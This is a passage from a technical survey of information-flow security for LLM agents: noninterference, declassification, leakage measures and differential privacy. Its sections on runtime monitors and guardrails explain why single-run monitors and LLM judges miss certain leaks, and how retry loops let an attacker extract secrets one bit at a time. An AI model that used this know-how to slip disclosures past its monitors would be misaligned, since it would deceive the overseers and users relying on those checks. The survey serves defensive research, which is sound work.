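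Probabilistic noninterference is the definition that suits a sampling model, applied jointly to everything the observer sees in a run, including text and tool calls. Components A and B show why the outputs must be considered together. If they choose a and b by tossing fair coins, each output alone is 0 or 1 with probability ½ whatever the secret is, but the pair reveals the secret.

Proving that a system meets this definition is harder. Lamport and Schneider's method does not cover it, because the definition involves probabilities and not just the existence of runs. Clarkson and Schneider find that it is not hyperliveness, and that whether it is hypersafety depends on whether the system has finitely many states.

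Treating the random numbers as an extra input sometimes avoids the need to reason about probabilities. If, for any fixed random numbers, the low outputs are the same for every secret, and the random numbers do not depend on the secret, then the output probabilities are also the same for every secret. This test again compares two runs, but it is stricter than necessary. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin r and outputs h ⊕ r, where h is a secret bit. Someone who can't see r learns nothing about h, since the output is 0 or 1 with probability ½ for either value of h. The program still fails the test, because with r fixed, the output changes whenever h does.

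### Runs that never finish

Most methods of enforcing noninterference guarantee only a termination-insensitive version, which for a deterministic program compares only runs that finish. This matters for agents because a security check that blocks an action may end the run, and whether it does so can depend on a secret.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found that the obvious termination-insensitive definition, which compares output probabilities only among the runs that finish, does not work for programs that call a sampling language model. A counterexample is a program that tosses a fair coin and outputs 0 on heads. On tails, it loops forever if the secret h is 1 and outputs 1 otherwise.

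| Secret | Outputs 0 | Outputs 1 | Never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| h = 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ |

The secret h affects only whether the program finishes, so a termination-insensitive definition should accept the program. But the obvious definition compares output probabilities among the runs that finish, and it rejects the program because the probability of output 0 is ½ when h = 0 and 1 when h = 1.

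Garby and colleagues instead require the two distributions to be compatible, meaning that some third distribution, with a total of at most 1, gives every output at least as much probability as either of them does. Informally, letting more runs finish could make the two equal. In the example, the row for h = 0 can serve as the third distribution. The 0.9/0.1 system still fails, because the third distribution would have to give each output at least 0.9, for a total of 1.8. For programs that always finish, compatibility is the same as exact probabilistic noninterference.

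The definition also limits the leak, as measured by statistical distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the two probabilities of each output. Garby and colleagues prove that this distance is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. In the coin example, the distance and the average are both ¼. Garby and colleagues also prove that every program in their language for agents satisfies the definition.

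If an agent nearly always finishes, the bound keeps the leak from a single run small, but it does not limit what an attacker can learn by repeating runs. Garby and colleagues describe this problem in CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection that runs its information-flow checks inside a retry loop they do not cover. Whether a check blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about the secret, and an attacker who can trigger more attempts can test a different bit each time. A termination-insensitive guarantee is therefore reasonable for an agent only if it also covers the software that restarts the agent, or if something else limits the number of restarts.

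## What a monitor that watches one run can enforce

Most guards around AI agents work while the agent runs. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes current defences as mostly rule-based checks on tool calls or prompts, and tests monitors that check a whole sequence of calls against a formal specification. These guards check one run at a time, whereas noninterference is a relation between runs. Such a guard can still prevent leaks, but only by also blocking harmless behaviour.

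### Schneider's result

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, used the term "execution monitor" for any mechanism that watches the steps of a program and stops it when it is about to violate a policy. Examples are firewalls and the parts of an operating system that check access to files. A compiler that analyses the program text is not an execution monitor, because it has information about runs that have not happened.

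Schneider proved that execution monitors can enforce only safety properties. An execution monitor observes only the current run, so its decision cannot depend on what the program would have done with other inputs. The policy it enforces must therefore be a trace property. The monitor also cannot observe future steps, so when it stops a run, it rules out every continuation, including any that would otherwise have been acceptable. If it rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps. Every rejected run therefore has a finite prefix with no acceptable continuation, which is the definition of a safety property.

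A monitor that works by stopping the program still can't enforce some safety properties. For example, it can't enforce a rule that no user waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource, because time keeps passing after the program stops.

No execution monitor can enforce exactly noninterference, because noninterference is not a trace property. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent information flow enforce a stricter policy that ensures no information flows but also rules out some runs of secure programs. His example is the rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor for this rule starts in the state "no file read", where it allows every step. A file read moves it to the state "file read", where it stops the program at any attempt to send a message and allows every other step.

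Suppose the program is deterministic and the file is its only secret. The program can't use the file in messages it sends before reading it, and it sends nothing afterwards, so its messages are the same whatever the file contains. Schneider warns that this works only if the rule covers every way of sending a message, and some of these may be hard to find. An AI agent, for example, could send one through a web search or a calendar invitation.

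The rule would prevent the scheduling assistant from ever making a proposal, since the assistant has to read the calendar first. A milder rule would let it offer only the earliest free slot, but no rule for single runs that prevents every leak can allow much more freedom. If a rule allowed two different offers for the same request and free/busy times, an assistant could choose between them according to the private reason and still obey the rule in every run. A rule that prevents every such leak must therefore allow only one offer for each combination of request and free/busy times, which leaves the language model nothing to decide.

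### The purpose condition

Pandey and colleagues apply this limit to agents whose guards authorise one action at a time. For each trace t, they write low(t) for the request and other low inputs, hi(t) for the private context the agent may read, and obs(t) for what it discloses. The user's policy supplies two functions. The declassification function D keeps the part of the private context that disclosures may depend on. The abstraction α keeps the features of a disclosure that matter to the policy. A system, represented by its set of traces S, must then satisfy the following purpose condition:

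```
for all t and t′ in S,
    if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)),
    then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))
```

In the scheduling example, D keeps whether each slot is free or busy and drops the reasons. The abstraction α keeps the slots offered, any reason given for them, the level of detail and the recipient. The condition therefore requires that two runs with the same request and free/busy times offer the same slots to the same people.

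Choosing D and α can take a lot of judgment. If α kept nothing, for instance, every assistant would pass. Pandey and colleagues prove that the condition is always a 2-safety property, and that it is a trace property only if D and α are chosen so that no pair of runs could violate it.

Their central theorem is that a monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of the purpose condition. The reasoning is the same as in the four-trace proof. For any trace t, there is an assistant that makes the offer in t whenever it receives the same request and free/busy times, whatever the reasons are, and makes some fixed offer otherwise. This assistant satisfies the purpose condition and can produce t, so an alarm on t would be a false alarm. The monitor therefore cannot raise an alarm on any trace, including those of assistants that leak.

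The proof makes no assumption about how the monitor reaches its decision, so it covers anything from a short list of rules to the most capable language model, including monitors that can read the private reasons. The proof also implies that a monitor that catches even one leaking run must raise an alarm on a run that a harmless assistant could have produced. *PACE* (2026), which presents a guard that can weaken or block an agent's tool calls, accordingly uses probabilistic noninterference as a standard for comparison and does not claim that the guard achieves it.

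Pandey and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that sample their output. Their monitor sees the request, the free/busy times and the offer from one run. Any such observation could have come from either an assistant whose offers are independent of the reasons or one whose offers depend on them, so any decision the monitor makes is wrong for one of the two.

Comparing runs removes this obstacle but gives only statistical evidence. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, calculates that a tester needs on the order of 1/ε² runs for each value of the secret to distinguish an agent that ignores the secret from one whose output probabilities shift by ε. If an interview raises the probability of slot 11 by ten percentage points, the tester needs roughly a hundred runs with each reason; if it raises the probability by one point, the tester needs roughly ten thousand with each.

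### Allowing some false alarms

Under the theorem, an alarm is false if any harmless assistant could have produced the run, however unlikely that is. Most engineers would accept some false alarms in exchange for catching real leaks, and Xu calculates how much they could gain by doing so.

Let P₀ be the distribution of transcripts from clean runs and P₁ the distribution from leaking runs. A monitor's balanced accuracy is the average of the share of clean runs it approves and the share of leaking runs it blocks, so a coin toss scores ½. Xu's bound is

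```
balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁)
```

where TV is the statistical distance between the two distributions. If A is the set of transcripts the monitor approves, its balanced accuracy is ½ + ½(P₀(A) − P₁(A)), and this difference is never larger than the statistical distance. A monitor reaches the bound by approving exactly the transcripts that are more probable in clean runs.

Suppose a monitor sees only the slot that the assistant offers. Clean assistants offer slot 10 in 90% of runs and slot 11 in 10%, while leaking assistants offer each slot half the time. The statistical distance between the two distributions is 0.4, so the best possible balanced accuracy is 0.7. The monitor achieves this by blocking every offer of slot 11, which catches half the leaking runs and blocks a tenth of the clean ones. Now suppose instead that one busy slot in ten is an interview, and a leaking assistant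 offers slot 11 exactly when the busy slot is an interview. It then offers slot 11 in 10% of runs, as clean assistants do, so the distance is zero and the best possible balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as guessing at random.

Xu also measured how close language models come to the bound, testing nine older models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4, on 40 types of personal data. In each transcript, an assistant that serves several customers gives one of them a value, such as a delivery address, that belongs either to that customer or to somebody else. When the two values were interchangeable, the models detected leaks no better than chance, as the bound requires. When the leaked value was always of the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of an address, a 20-line program scored 100%, but the models averaged only 60.9%. Much of this shortfall came from their instructions. When Xu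 told the models to check whether the value was of the right type, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%.

### Nine judges and a live agent

Pandey and colleagues used a solver to construct the two runs of the scheduling assistant. The solver paired two copies of a small model of the assistant (self-composition), required both to have the same request and free/busy times, and searched for the shortest pair of runs with different disclosures. The researchers then asked nine language models to judge the result in ten scenarios, three times each. The judges first saw the actions one at a time and could block any of them. As controls, they judged a harmless version, in which both runs offer the same slot, and an obvious violation, in which the agent forwards data to an outsider. Finally, the judges saw the two leaking runs together. The table gives the number of trials, out of 30, in which each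 judge objected.

| Judge | Flagged the pair when shown both runs | Blocked an action in the leaking pair | Blocked a harmless action | Blocked the obvious violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30 | 3 | 1 | 30 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 17 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 0 | 2 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, Qwen3.7-max, Qwen3-30B (each) | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

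All nine judges blocked the obvious violation every time, so they were not approving everything. Kimi's three blocks look like general caution, because it also blocked a harmless action once and had no way to compare the runs. The repetitions were run at temperature zero and mainly measure whether a judge is consistent, so the evidence effectively comes from ten scenarios.

The results for both runs together are harder to interpret because the published table doesn't show how often the same judges flagged a harmless pair. A judge that flagged every pair would also score 30 out of 30. The judges clearly responded to the second run, but we can't tell how many false alarms they would raise in use. Llama's score of 17 shows that a model can miss the leak even when it sees both runs.

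Pandey and colleagues then tested whether a live agent leaks in this way. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a scheduling agent, keeping the free/busy times the same in every episode and varying only the hidden reason for a busy slot between two options. They preregistered the experiment, interleaved the two conditions, and required the agent to share slots in most episodes, so that refusing to share would not count as keeping the reason secret. They found no leak in 80 episodes, which gives a 95% upper bound of 3.7% on the failure rate. A per-episode rate is an awkward measure here because the violation is a difference between episodes, and the result covers only one model and one task.

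An initial analysis found a statistically significant difference between the two conditions that persisted across random seeds. When Pandey and colleagues read the raw outputs, they saw that the agent had offered identical slots in both. The difference came from a program that counted a particular word, and the agent's wording happened to differ between conditions. They discarded the finding because α does not keep wording, which is reasonable for a policy about slots. But if the people offered the slots also received the wording, and it varied consistently with the reason, a stricter α would count it as a leak.

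Xu reports a similar mishap with an earlier version of the benchmark. Two language models had certified it as sound, but in 25 of 28 comparable cases, the leaked value was the larger or later of the two values. This pattern made the leaks identifiable, and correcting it invalidated three of Xu's findings.

Pandey and colleagues also surveyed six guardrails, including CaMeL and FIDES, two systems that track information flow around agents. They judged each one by its published design, without running its code. None of the designs compares two runs, so by the theorem none can detect violations of the purpose condition without false alarms, however well it is implemented. For other kinds of violation, the survey gives only an upper limit on what each guardrail can catch. The tasks were synthetic, and the models of the system were small enough to enumerate every run. The study therefore shows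 that guards can miss this type of leak, but it does not measure how often working agents leak this way.

A separate experiment concerns consent, and a single run can show that an agent has exceeded it. The user of a calendar agent limits total disclosure over the whole task, so disclosures that may each be acceptable alone can together exceed the limit. Pandey and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B on this task 60 times under each of three guards.

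| Guard | Runs that exceeded the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| Checks each action against the declared purpose | 20 of 60 |
| Keeps a running total of disclosures | 0 of 60 |

The difference between 22 and 20 could easily be due to chance. The guard with the running total prevented every violation and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, even without a guard. Each violation of the limit has a finite bad prefix ending with the disclosure that exceeds it, so Schneider's result allows an execution monitor to prevent these violations.

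### Comparing runs while the system works

A monitor that can compare runs is not subject to Schneider's limit. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) develops monitors for requirements written in HyperLTL, which extends an ordinary temporal logic so that a formula can refer to several traces at once. The runs may happen in parallel or one after another. In the sequential case, the monitor stores earlier traces and compares each new trace with them. The number of comparisons grows quickly, since a thousand runs form almost half a million pairs. Finkbeiner and colleagues use symmetries in the requirement to reduce the number of comparisons, and save memory by storing the shared beginnings of traces only once.

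Such a monitor finds a leak only if two suitable runs occur. A scheduling assistant may never receive the same request twice with the same free/busy times but different reasons for being busy, so the monitor would have to create the second run itself.

*Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (Devriese and Piessens, 2010) describes TightLip, an early system that Yumerefendi and colleagues built into the Linux kernel. When a process opens a confidential file, TightLip starts a near-identical copy of the process, gives the copy a version of the file without the secrets, and compares the system calls that the two make. If the calls differ, TightLip can block the call, kill the original process or replace it with the copy. After the first difference, further comparison means little because the two processes are doing different things.

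*AttriGuard* (2026) defends agents against prompt injection by comparing each proposed tool call with a "shadow" replay, in which outside text has less power to direct the agent. A shadow that ran freely would drift away from the main run and cause false alarms, so AttriGuard ties it to the main run's history. In a test for secrecy, this fix would hide some leaks, because the earlier actions in that history may already depend on the secret. Replays also cost money, and *AgentSentry* (2026) replays an agent's decision under up to four versions of its input and can repeat each replay several times.

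Random variation causes further false alarms. Xu points out that if a guard blocks whenever two replays differ, its false alarm rate is the probability that two harmless replays differ. For a language model that samples its output, this is close to 1. The guard therefore needs something like α to specify which differences count. In Xu's tests, comparing only the field the customer had asked about detected 99.7% of leaks in that field, but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Comparing the whole reply detected 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but flagged 75.7% of clean replies.

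### Secure multi-execution

Devriese and Piessens proposed secure multi-execution, which computes low outputs without access to the secret rather than looking for leaks. It runs a program once for each security level. With two levels, the low copy receives the real low inputs and default values in place of the high ones, and only its low outputs leave the system. The high copy receives all the real inputs, and only its high outputs leave the system. If the program reads a low input, the low copy reads it first and the high copy reuses the result.

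Denning and Denning's program sets y to 1, then changes it to 0 if x = 0. If the low copy runs with a default value of 0 for x, it always outputs y = 0, so the observer learns nothing about the real x.

Devriese and Piessens prove that if the low copy always runs first, every program in a deterministic language satisfies noninterference under secure multi-execution, including programs written to leak secrets through their timing or through whether they finish. They also prove that the scheme leaves the results of secure programs unchanged in every run that finishes, provided secrets do not affect whether the program finishes. The low outputs of such a program do not depend on secrets, so the low copy produces them correctly from the default values. The high copy has the real inputs and produces the correct high outputs. This is consistent with Schneider's result because secure multi-execution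 is not an execution monitor. It runs the program on inputs that the original run never had, and it replaces outputs as well as stopping them.

In the scheduling example, the basic scheme would hide the whole calendar from the low copy, including the free/busy times that the user has released. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Secure Multi-Execution* extends the scheme to handle declassification, so that the low copy can receive a released part of the secret.

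| | Low copy | High copy |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar it receives | free/busy times only | full calendar |
| Its messages reach colleagues | yes | no |
| Its messages reach the user | no | yes |

In runs A and B of the assistant, the low copy receives the same input, so the type of appointment cannot affect its offer. The high copy can still use the reasons to help the user, for example by reminding them that the team meeting comes straight after an interview. Devriese and Piessens expected the scheme to work for programs that make random choices, but left the proof for later. In this assistant, the low copy's offer depends only on the request, the free/busy times and its own random numbers. If those numbers are independent of the reasons, each offer has the same probability whatever the reasons are, so checking this doesn't require collecting hundreds of runs.

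The obvious drawback is the extra computation. Devriese and Piessens tested the scheme on JavaScript programs with two security levels. Most programs took at least twice as long when the copies ran one after the other. Running the copies in parallel on two processor cores added only 2% to 25% to the time, but used 50% to 100% more memory. One program that spent much of its time waiting for inputs and outputs even ran faster, because the copies could wait at the same time. An agent with two levels would need roughly twice as many calls to the language model.

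Enforcement takes much longer with more security levels. In *Transparent IFC Enforcement*, Algehed and Flanagan (2020) prove that all mechanisms that make every program secure without changing the behaviour of already secure programs are equivalent to multi-execution, up to polynomial differences in running time. If the mechanism treats the program as a black box, its running time grows exponentially with the number of people whose data it must keep apart. With ten people, a message may reflect any of 1,024 combinations of their data.

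Running two copies also creates coordination problems. Each copy samples its own text, so the low copy might offer slot 10 to the colleagues while the high copy tells the user that it offered slot 11. The software can prevent this by showing the low copy's message to the high copy, since information may flow from low to high. An action that only the high copy attempts is harder to handle. Suppose the high copy finds the interview and tries to look up the company on the web. The search is visible outside, so only the low copy may perform it, but the low copy has no access to the interview and never searches. Under the rules of Devriese and Piessens, the high copy then waits forever. An engineer could make the search fail instead, but the user still wouldn't get the information.

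The low copy may also do its own job less well. Letting the agent act only on the reduced version of its input would avoid a second run, but *AttriGuard* rejects this because the agent might miss details it needs for its tool calls. Free/busy times are enough for scheduling a meeting, and a calendar program can extract them with a few lines of code. But if the task were to summarise a project from private emails without revealing who is about to resign, somebody would have to decide which parts of the emails the low copy may see. A language model could select them, but it would have to read the secret, and its choices could then reveal that secret.

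## Permitted release and measured leakage

Under secure multi-execution, somebody has to decide which part of a secret the low copy may receive. Strict noninterference allows only one answer, which is none of it, and few useful systems could work on those terms. Clarkson, Myers and Schneider (2005), in *Belief in Information Flow*, use the example of a password checker:

```
if p = g then a := 1 else a := 0
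```

Here p is the stored password, g is the user's guess, and a records whether the guess was right. If the guess is A, the program sets a to 1 when the password is A and to 0 when it is B. These two runs have the same low input but different low outputs, so the program violates noninterference, as does every working password checker. A program that summarises a secret file also violates it, because the summary must depend on what the file contains. *Declassification*, by Sabelfeld and Sands, gives two more examples: releasing the average of a secret list of salaries, and selling information to a buyer who receives the secret after paying.

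### Releasing a function of the secret

Pandey and colleagues' purpose condition is one case of a general definition of declassification. The policy names a function f of the secret, like their D, whose value the observer may learn. With the public inputs fixed, the system must look the same to the observer for any two secrets m and n with f(m) = f(n). If f is constant, this is ordinary noninterference, and if f(m) = m, it restricts nothing. Sabelfeld and Sands give parity as an example between these extremes. If the observer may learn whether a secret number is odd or even, the system must look the same for 4 and 10 but may look different for 4 and 7.

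The definition compares the secrets' values at the start of the run, so it also rules out a program that tampers with them before the release. Suppose a company may publish the average of two salaries, and a program copies the first salary over the second before computing the average. For salaries of 40 and 60 it publishes 40, and for 50 and 50 it publishes 50. Both pairs average 50 but the outputs differ, so the program violates the policy, even though it publishes only the result of an averaging step.

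Releases that seem harmless separately can reveal a secret together. Anyone who knows the average salary of ten employees and the average for nine of them can work out the tenth salary. A policy that allows both averages to be released therefore also allows the tenth salary to be revealed.

Sabelfeld and Sands point out that, under this definition, a policy allowing a program to publish a file in encrypted form also allows it to publish the file itself. If the encryption function f is one-to-one, then f(m) = f(n) only when m = n, so the condition no longer restricts anything. The definition does not account for how hard it is to compute m from f(m).

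For a summary by a language model, even specifying f is hard. If f is whatever the model writes, every model passes, including one that copies the whole file. The user needs a description of the permitted content that doesn't refer to the model, such as "the project's deadlines and current status". A program could compare the deadlines in two sets of emails, but deciding whether both sets describe the same status takes judgment.

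### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands classify release policies by what information a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. Choosing f specifies only what is released. Their example is a policy that reveals at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase, for logging. An attacker who can choose which digits are revealed can get all sixteen in four purchases by asking for different ones each time.

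A policy on "who" controls a release might name an owner for each piece of data and let only the owner release it. A "where" policy might require released data to take a particular route, as in Rushby's encryption device, or allow releases only at marked statements in the program. A "when" policy might hold back a software key until the buyer's payment has arrived. Sabelfeld and Sands also use "when" for policies that let a secret leak only very slowly or with very small probability.

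A program can satisfy a policy on one of these questions and fail on another. In the following program, h is secret, l is public, and the policy permits the release of h × h:

```
if true then l := h × h
else l := declassify(h × h)
```

The observer learns only the square, which the policy allows. But the program always takes the first branch, which contains no declassify statement, so a reviewer who read only the declassify statements would miss the release.

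*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime for language model agents in which each release is valid for one transfer of an exact payload by a specified actor to a specified destination. The runtime does not establish noninterference, and it can't control what the recipient does afterwards. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), the model may propose a value to release, such as a time interval, but trusted code has to check it and issue the release for a specified field.

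### Attackers who influence a release

Text from a stranger can still influence what an agent proposes to release. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic study robust declassification in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*. This requirement allows a system to release secrets only if an attacker cannot affect what it releases or whether it releases anything.

Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, give the example p := u × s, where s is secret and u starts at 0. The attacker can read p and change u.

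| | Output if s = 3 | Output if s = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker leaves u at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker sets u to 1 | 3 | 5 |

An attacker learns s by interfering but nothing by only watching, so the release is not robust. Myers and colleagues define robustness by comparing four runs, which pair two secrets with two attacks. If the two secrets look the same to the attacker under one attack, and the program finishes in both cases, they must look the same under every other attack. They prove that a check of the program text can guarantee robustness. Roughly, the check permits a release only if untrusted data can affect neither the value released nor whether the program reaches the release statement.

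Robustness would rule out an attack in which an email tells an agent to forward the top message in the mailbox, because a stranger's text determines what leaves the system. But it would also rule out many things users want. A password checker is not robust, because the person logging in chooses the guess. Someone who guesses A cannot tell whether the password is B or C, but someone who guesses B can. *The Duality of Information Flow* (2026) applies robust declassification to a password checker to resist repeated guessing, with the result that, for untrusted data, it is as if the release had never happened. A similar problem arises for an agent that summarises a mailbox, since anyone who can email the user can affect the summary.

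Myers and colleagues therefore add endorsement, an explicit statement that the program may treat some untrusted data as trusted. This weakens the guarantee to what they call qualified robustness, which disregards the influence an attacker has through endorsed values. The designer has to justify each endorsement separately, and it is easy to get one wrong. Kanniwadi and Myers describe a sealed-bid auction in which Bob can't read Alice's bid but can set his own to "Alice's bid plus 1". If the auctioneer's program endorses Bob's bid, he wins by the smallest possible margin. They call this "mauling" and propose requiring that for any attacker who can maul data, there is an equivalent attacker who can only supply values of his own.

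They redefine robust declassification in the same way, requiring that every attacker have an equivalent passive one, who reads but changes nothing. This avoids a problem with comparing arbitrary attacks. For example, a program might output u₁ if a secret bit is 1 and 1 − u₂ if it is 0, where the attacker controls u₁ and u₂, and both start at 0. A passive attacker learns the bit. An attacker who sets u₁ to 1 gets the output 1 in both cases and learns nothing, so a definition that compares all attacks would count the passive attacker as gaining something. Earlier definitions needed extra conditions to exclude such "inept" attackers. The new one doesn't, because a passive attacker who knows the bit can reproduce whatever the inept one sees.

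### Three measures of one leak

These policies don't limit how much a permitted release reveals. We can compare the usual measures of leakage using the system that reports a secret bit correctly with probability 0.9, assuming the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. This system violates probabilistic noninterference.

Shannon leakage is the average reduction in the observer's uncertainty. A uniform bit has 1 bit of uncertainty. After the report, the observer is 90% sure of the answer, which leaves

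−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits.

The leakage is therefore 0.531 bits. If the system reported on a very long list of independent secret bits, telling the observer the whole list would then take only about 0.469 more bits per secret bit.

This average is a poor guide to the risk that an attacker guesses a secret. Suppose the secret is a uniform 64-bit key. One program reveals the whole key when its last three bits are all zero, and otherwise reveals only that they are not all zero. Another always reveals the first 8 bits. The Shannon leakage is about 8.2 bits for the first program and 8 bits for the second. But an attacker's chance of guessing the key in one try is just over 1/8 after running the first program and 1/2⁵⁶ after running the second.

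Smith (2011) surveys a theory that measures this risk directly. Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which an observation raises the chance of guessing the secret in one try. For the noisy report, the chance rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the leakage is log₂(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.848 bits. This figure depends on what the observer believed beforehand. If he already thought the bit was 1 with probability 0.95, he would guess 1 whatever the report was, and the min-entropy leakage would be zero. The report would still change his confidence that the bit was 1, to about 99.4% if the report was 1 and 68% if the report was 0.

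The differential privacy parameter, ε, does not depend on prior beliefs. It is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the probabilities of the same output under two secrets, here ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.20, so no report can change anyone's odds on the secret by more than a factor of 9. The observer who starts at 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, ends at 171 to 1 or 19 to 9, depending on the report.

Because ε measures the worst case, it can be large even when hardly anything leaks on average. A system that reveals a secret bit once in a billion runs, and otherwise outputs nothing, leaks a billionth of a bit by Shannon's measure. Its ε is infinite, because the output "1" is possible for one value of the secret and impossible for the other. Researchers usually allow a small probability, δ, to cover such events.

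### How repeated queries add up

If the system adds fresh noise each time it reports on the same bit, the three measures grow differently:

| Reports | Shannon leakage | Min-entropy leakage | ε | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.531 | 0.848 | 2.20 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.742 | 0.848 | 4.39 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.862 | 0.959 | 6.59 | 97.2% |

The second report doesn't improve the observer's best guess, because he is back at even odds when the two reports disagree. He does learn how far to trust his guess, so the Shannon leakage still rises. Neither the Shannon leakage nor the leakage measured by the best guess can exceed 1 bit, the size of the secret. The parameter ε grows by ln 9 with every report, because each report can change the odds by a factor of 9, and three identical reports change them by 9³ = 729. The sum of the ε values is therefore a safe budget for any number of queries.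 A system that stored its first noisy report and repeated it would leak nothing further.

The measured leakage of a password check can vary greatly with the choice of measure. For a uniform four-digit PIN, one guess leaks about 0.0015 bits by Shannon's measure. The min-entropy leakage is 1 bit, because seeing the result doubles the attacker's chance of naming the PIN correctly, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. ε is infinite, because a correct guess rules out every other PIN. After k different guesses, the chance of naming the PIN is k + 1 in 10,000, so after 9,999 the attacker is certain to know it. The checker's security therefore depends mostly on how many attempts it allows.

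Attackers can also choose each query based on earlier answers. *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* analyses this case. If the checker revealed whether the PIN was above a given number, an attacker who fixed all the questions in advance would need 9,999 of them to be sure of finding it. An attacker who halved the remaining range with each question would need at most 14.

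### Differential privacy for training data

Language models can memorise parts of their training text, and users can sometimes extract these passages. Here the secret is a record in the training data, and the output is the trained model. Differential privacy compares training on two datasets, X and X′, that differ in one record. Let M be the training procedure, which involves random choices. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

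```
Pr(M(X) is in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(X′) is in S) + δ
           for all such X and X′ and every set S of possible models
```

If ε and δ were both zero, differential privacy would be probabilistic noninterference with one record as the secret. Replacing every record, one at a time, would then leave the output probabilities unchanged, so the model could learn nothing from its data. A positive ε lets many records together shape the model while limiting the influence of each. The guarantee also covers everything the model later writes, provided the model has no other access to the training data.

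Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of records and computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the model's weights to predict those records better. An unusual record can have a very large gradient and leave a visible mark on the weights. The standard private method, DP-SGD, changes each step:

1. Choose a batch at random and compute a separate gradient for each record.
2. Clip the gradients, which means shortening any that are longer than a limit C to length C.
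3. Add up the clipped gradients and add random Gaussian noise in proportion to C.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.

Clipping ensures that one record can shift the sum by at most C, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect. The random choice of batch also helps, because an attacker doesn't know which steps used the record. An accounting program then bounds the total privacy loss over all steps.

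In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) at Google trained a language model with 1 billion parameters this way. They used the Gemma 2 data mixture of about 13 trillion tokens and trained for 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. Their guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

The standard deviation of the noise was about 0.61 times the clipping limit, so one sequence could shift the sum by up to 1.6 standard deviations. The noise alone would not hide a shift of that size well from someone who knew the sequence was in the batch. But 13 trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, so a given sequence has only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in a given batch.

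An ε of 2.0 is only slightly below the value for the noisy bit. At this ε, an attacker who starts at even odds can become at most about 88% sure that a particular sequence was in the training data, and actual attacks may be much less successful. Sinha and colleagues took about a million training samples, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or approximate matches, while every Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some memorisation. The test covers only one kind of attack, and a weaker model might reproduce less of its training data even without differential privacy.

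VaultGemma is clearly weaker than a recent model of similar size:

| Benchmark score | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier, but VaultGemma scores well below GPT-2 (2019) on HellaSwag. Private training does not account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 architecture and training recipe.

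### Secrets that private training does not protect

The guarantee applies to each sequence separately, but a secret may occur in many. Sinha and colleagues state that their sampling can include the same document up to seven times, and that repeated sequences count as separate units. The general bound for a secret in seven sequences is ε = 14, which allows the odds to change by a factor of about 1.2 million and so gives almost no protection. A phone number on a hundred web pages has even less. Protection is also weaker for long documents, because the training software splits them across several sequences.

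Engineers can choose a larger unit, such as everything one person wrote, but they then have to limit each person's total influence on the model. This still would not protect a company secret that fifty employees mention in their emails. Applying differential privacy only in fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller dataset, does not protect the original training data. Sinha and colleagues point out that the model may already have memorised sensitive text from that data.

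Differential privacy in training also does not protect secrets in the prompt. The definition compares models trained on different data, whereas the scheduling assistant leaks because the same model gives different answers for different calendars. VaultGemma could have a perfect guarantee for its training data and still repeat a confidential calendar entry word for word.

One could instead apply the definition to prompts and require similar output probabilities for any two calendars. With a small ε, however, the assistant's offers could hardly depend on when the user was free, even though they have to.

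## How noninterference is proved for ordinary programs

A monitor observes one run, but a program's text determines every run it could have. Anyone who has the text can therefore try to prove, before the program runs, that no secret affects the low outputs. One main method is to check each command against rules about labels, which is fast but rejects some secure programs. The other is to reason about two runs together, which is more exact but usually takes much more work.

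### Security types

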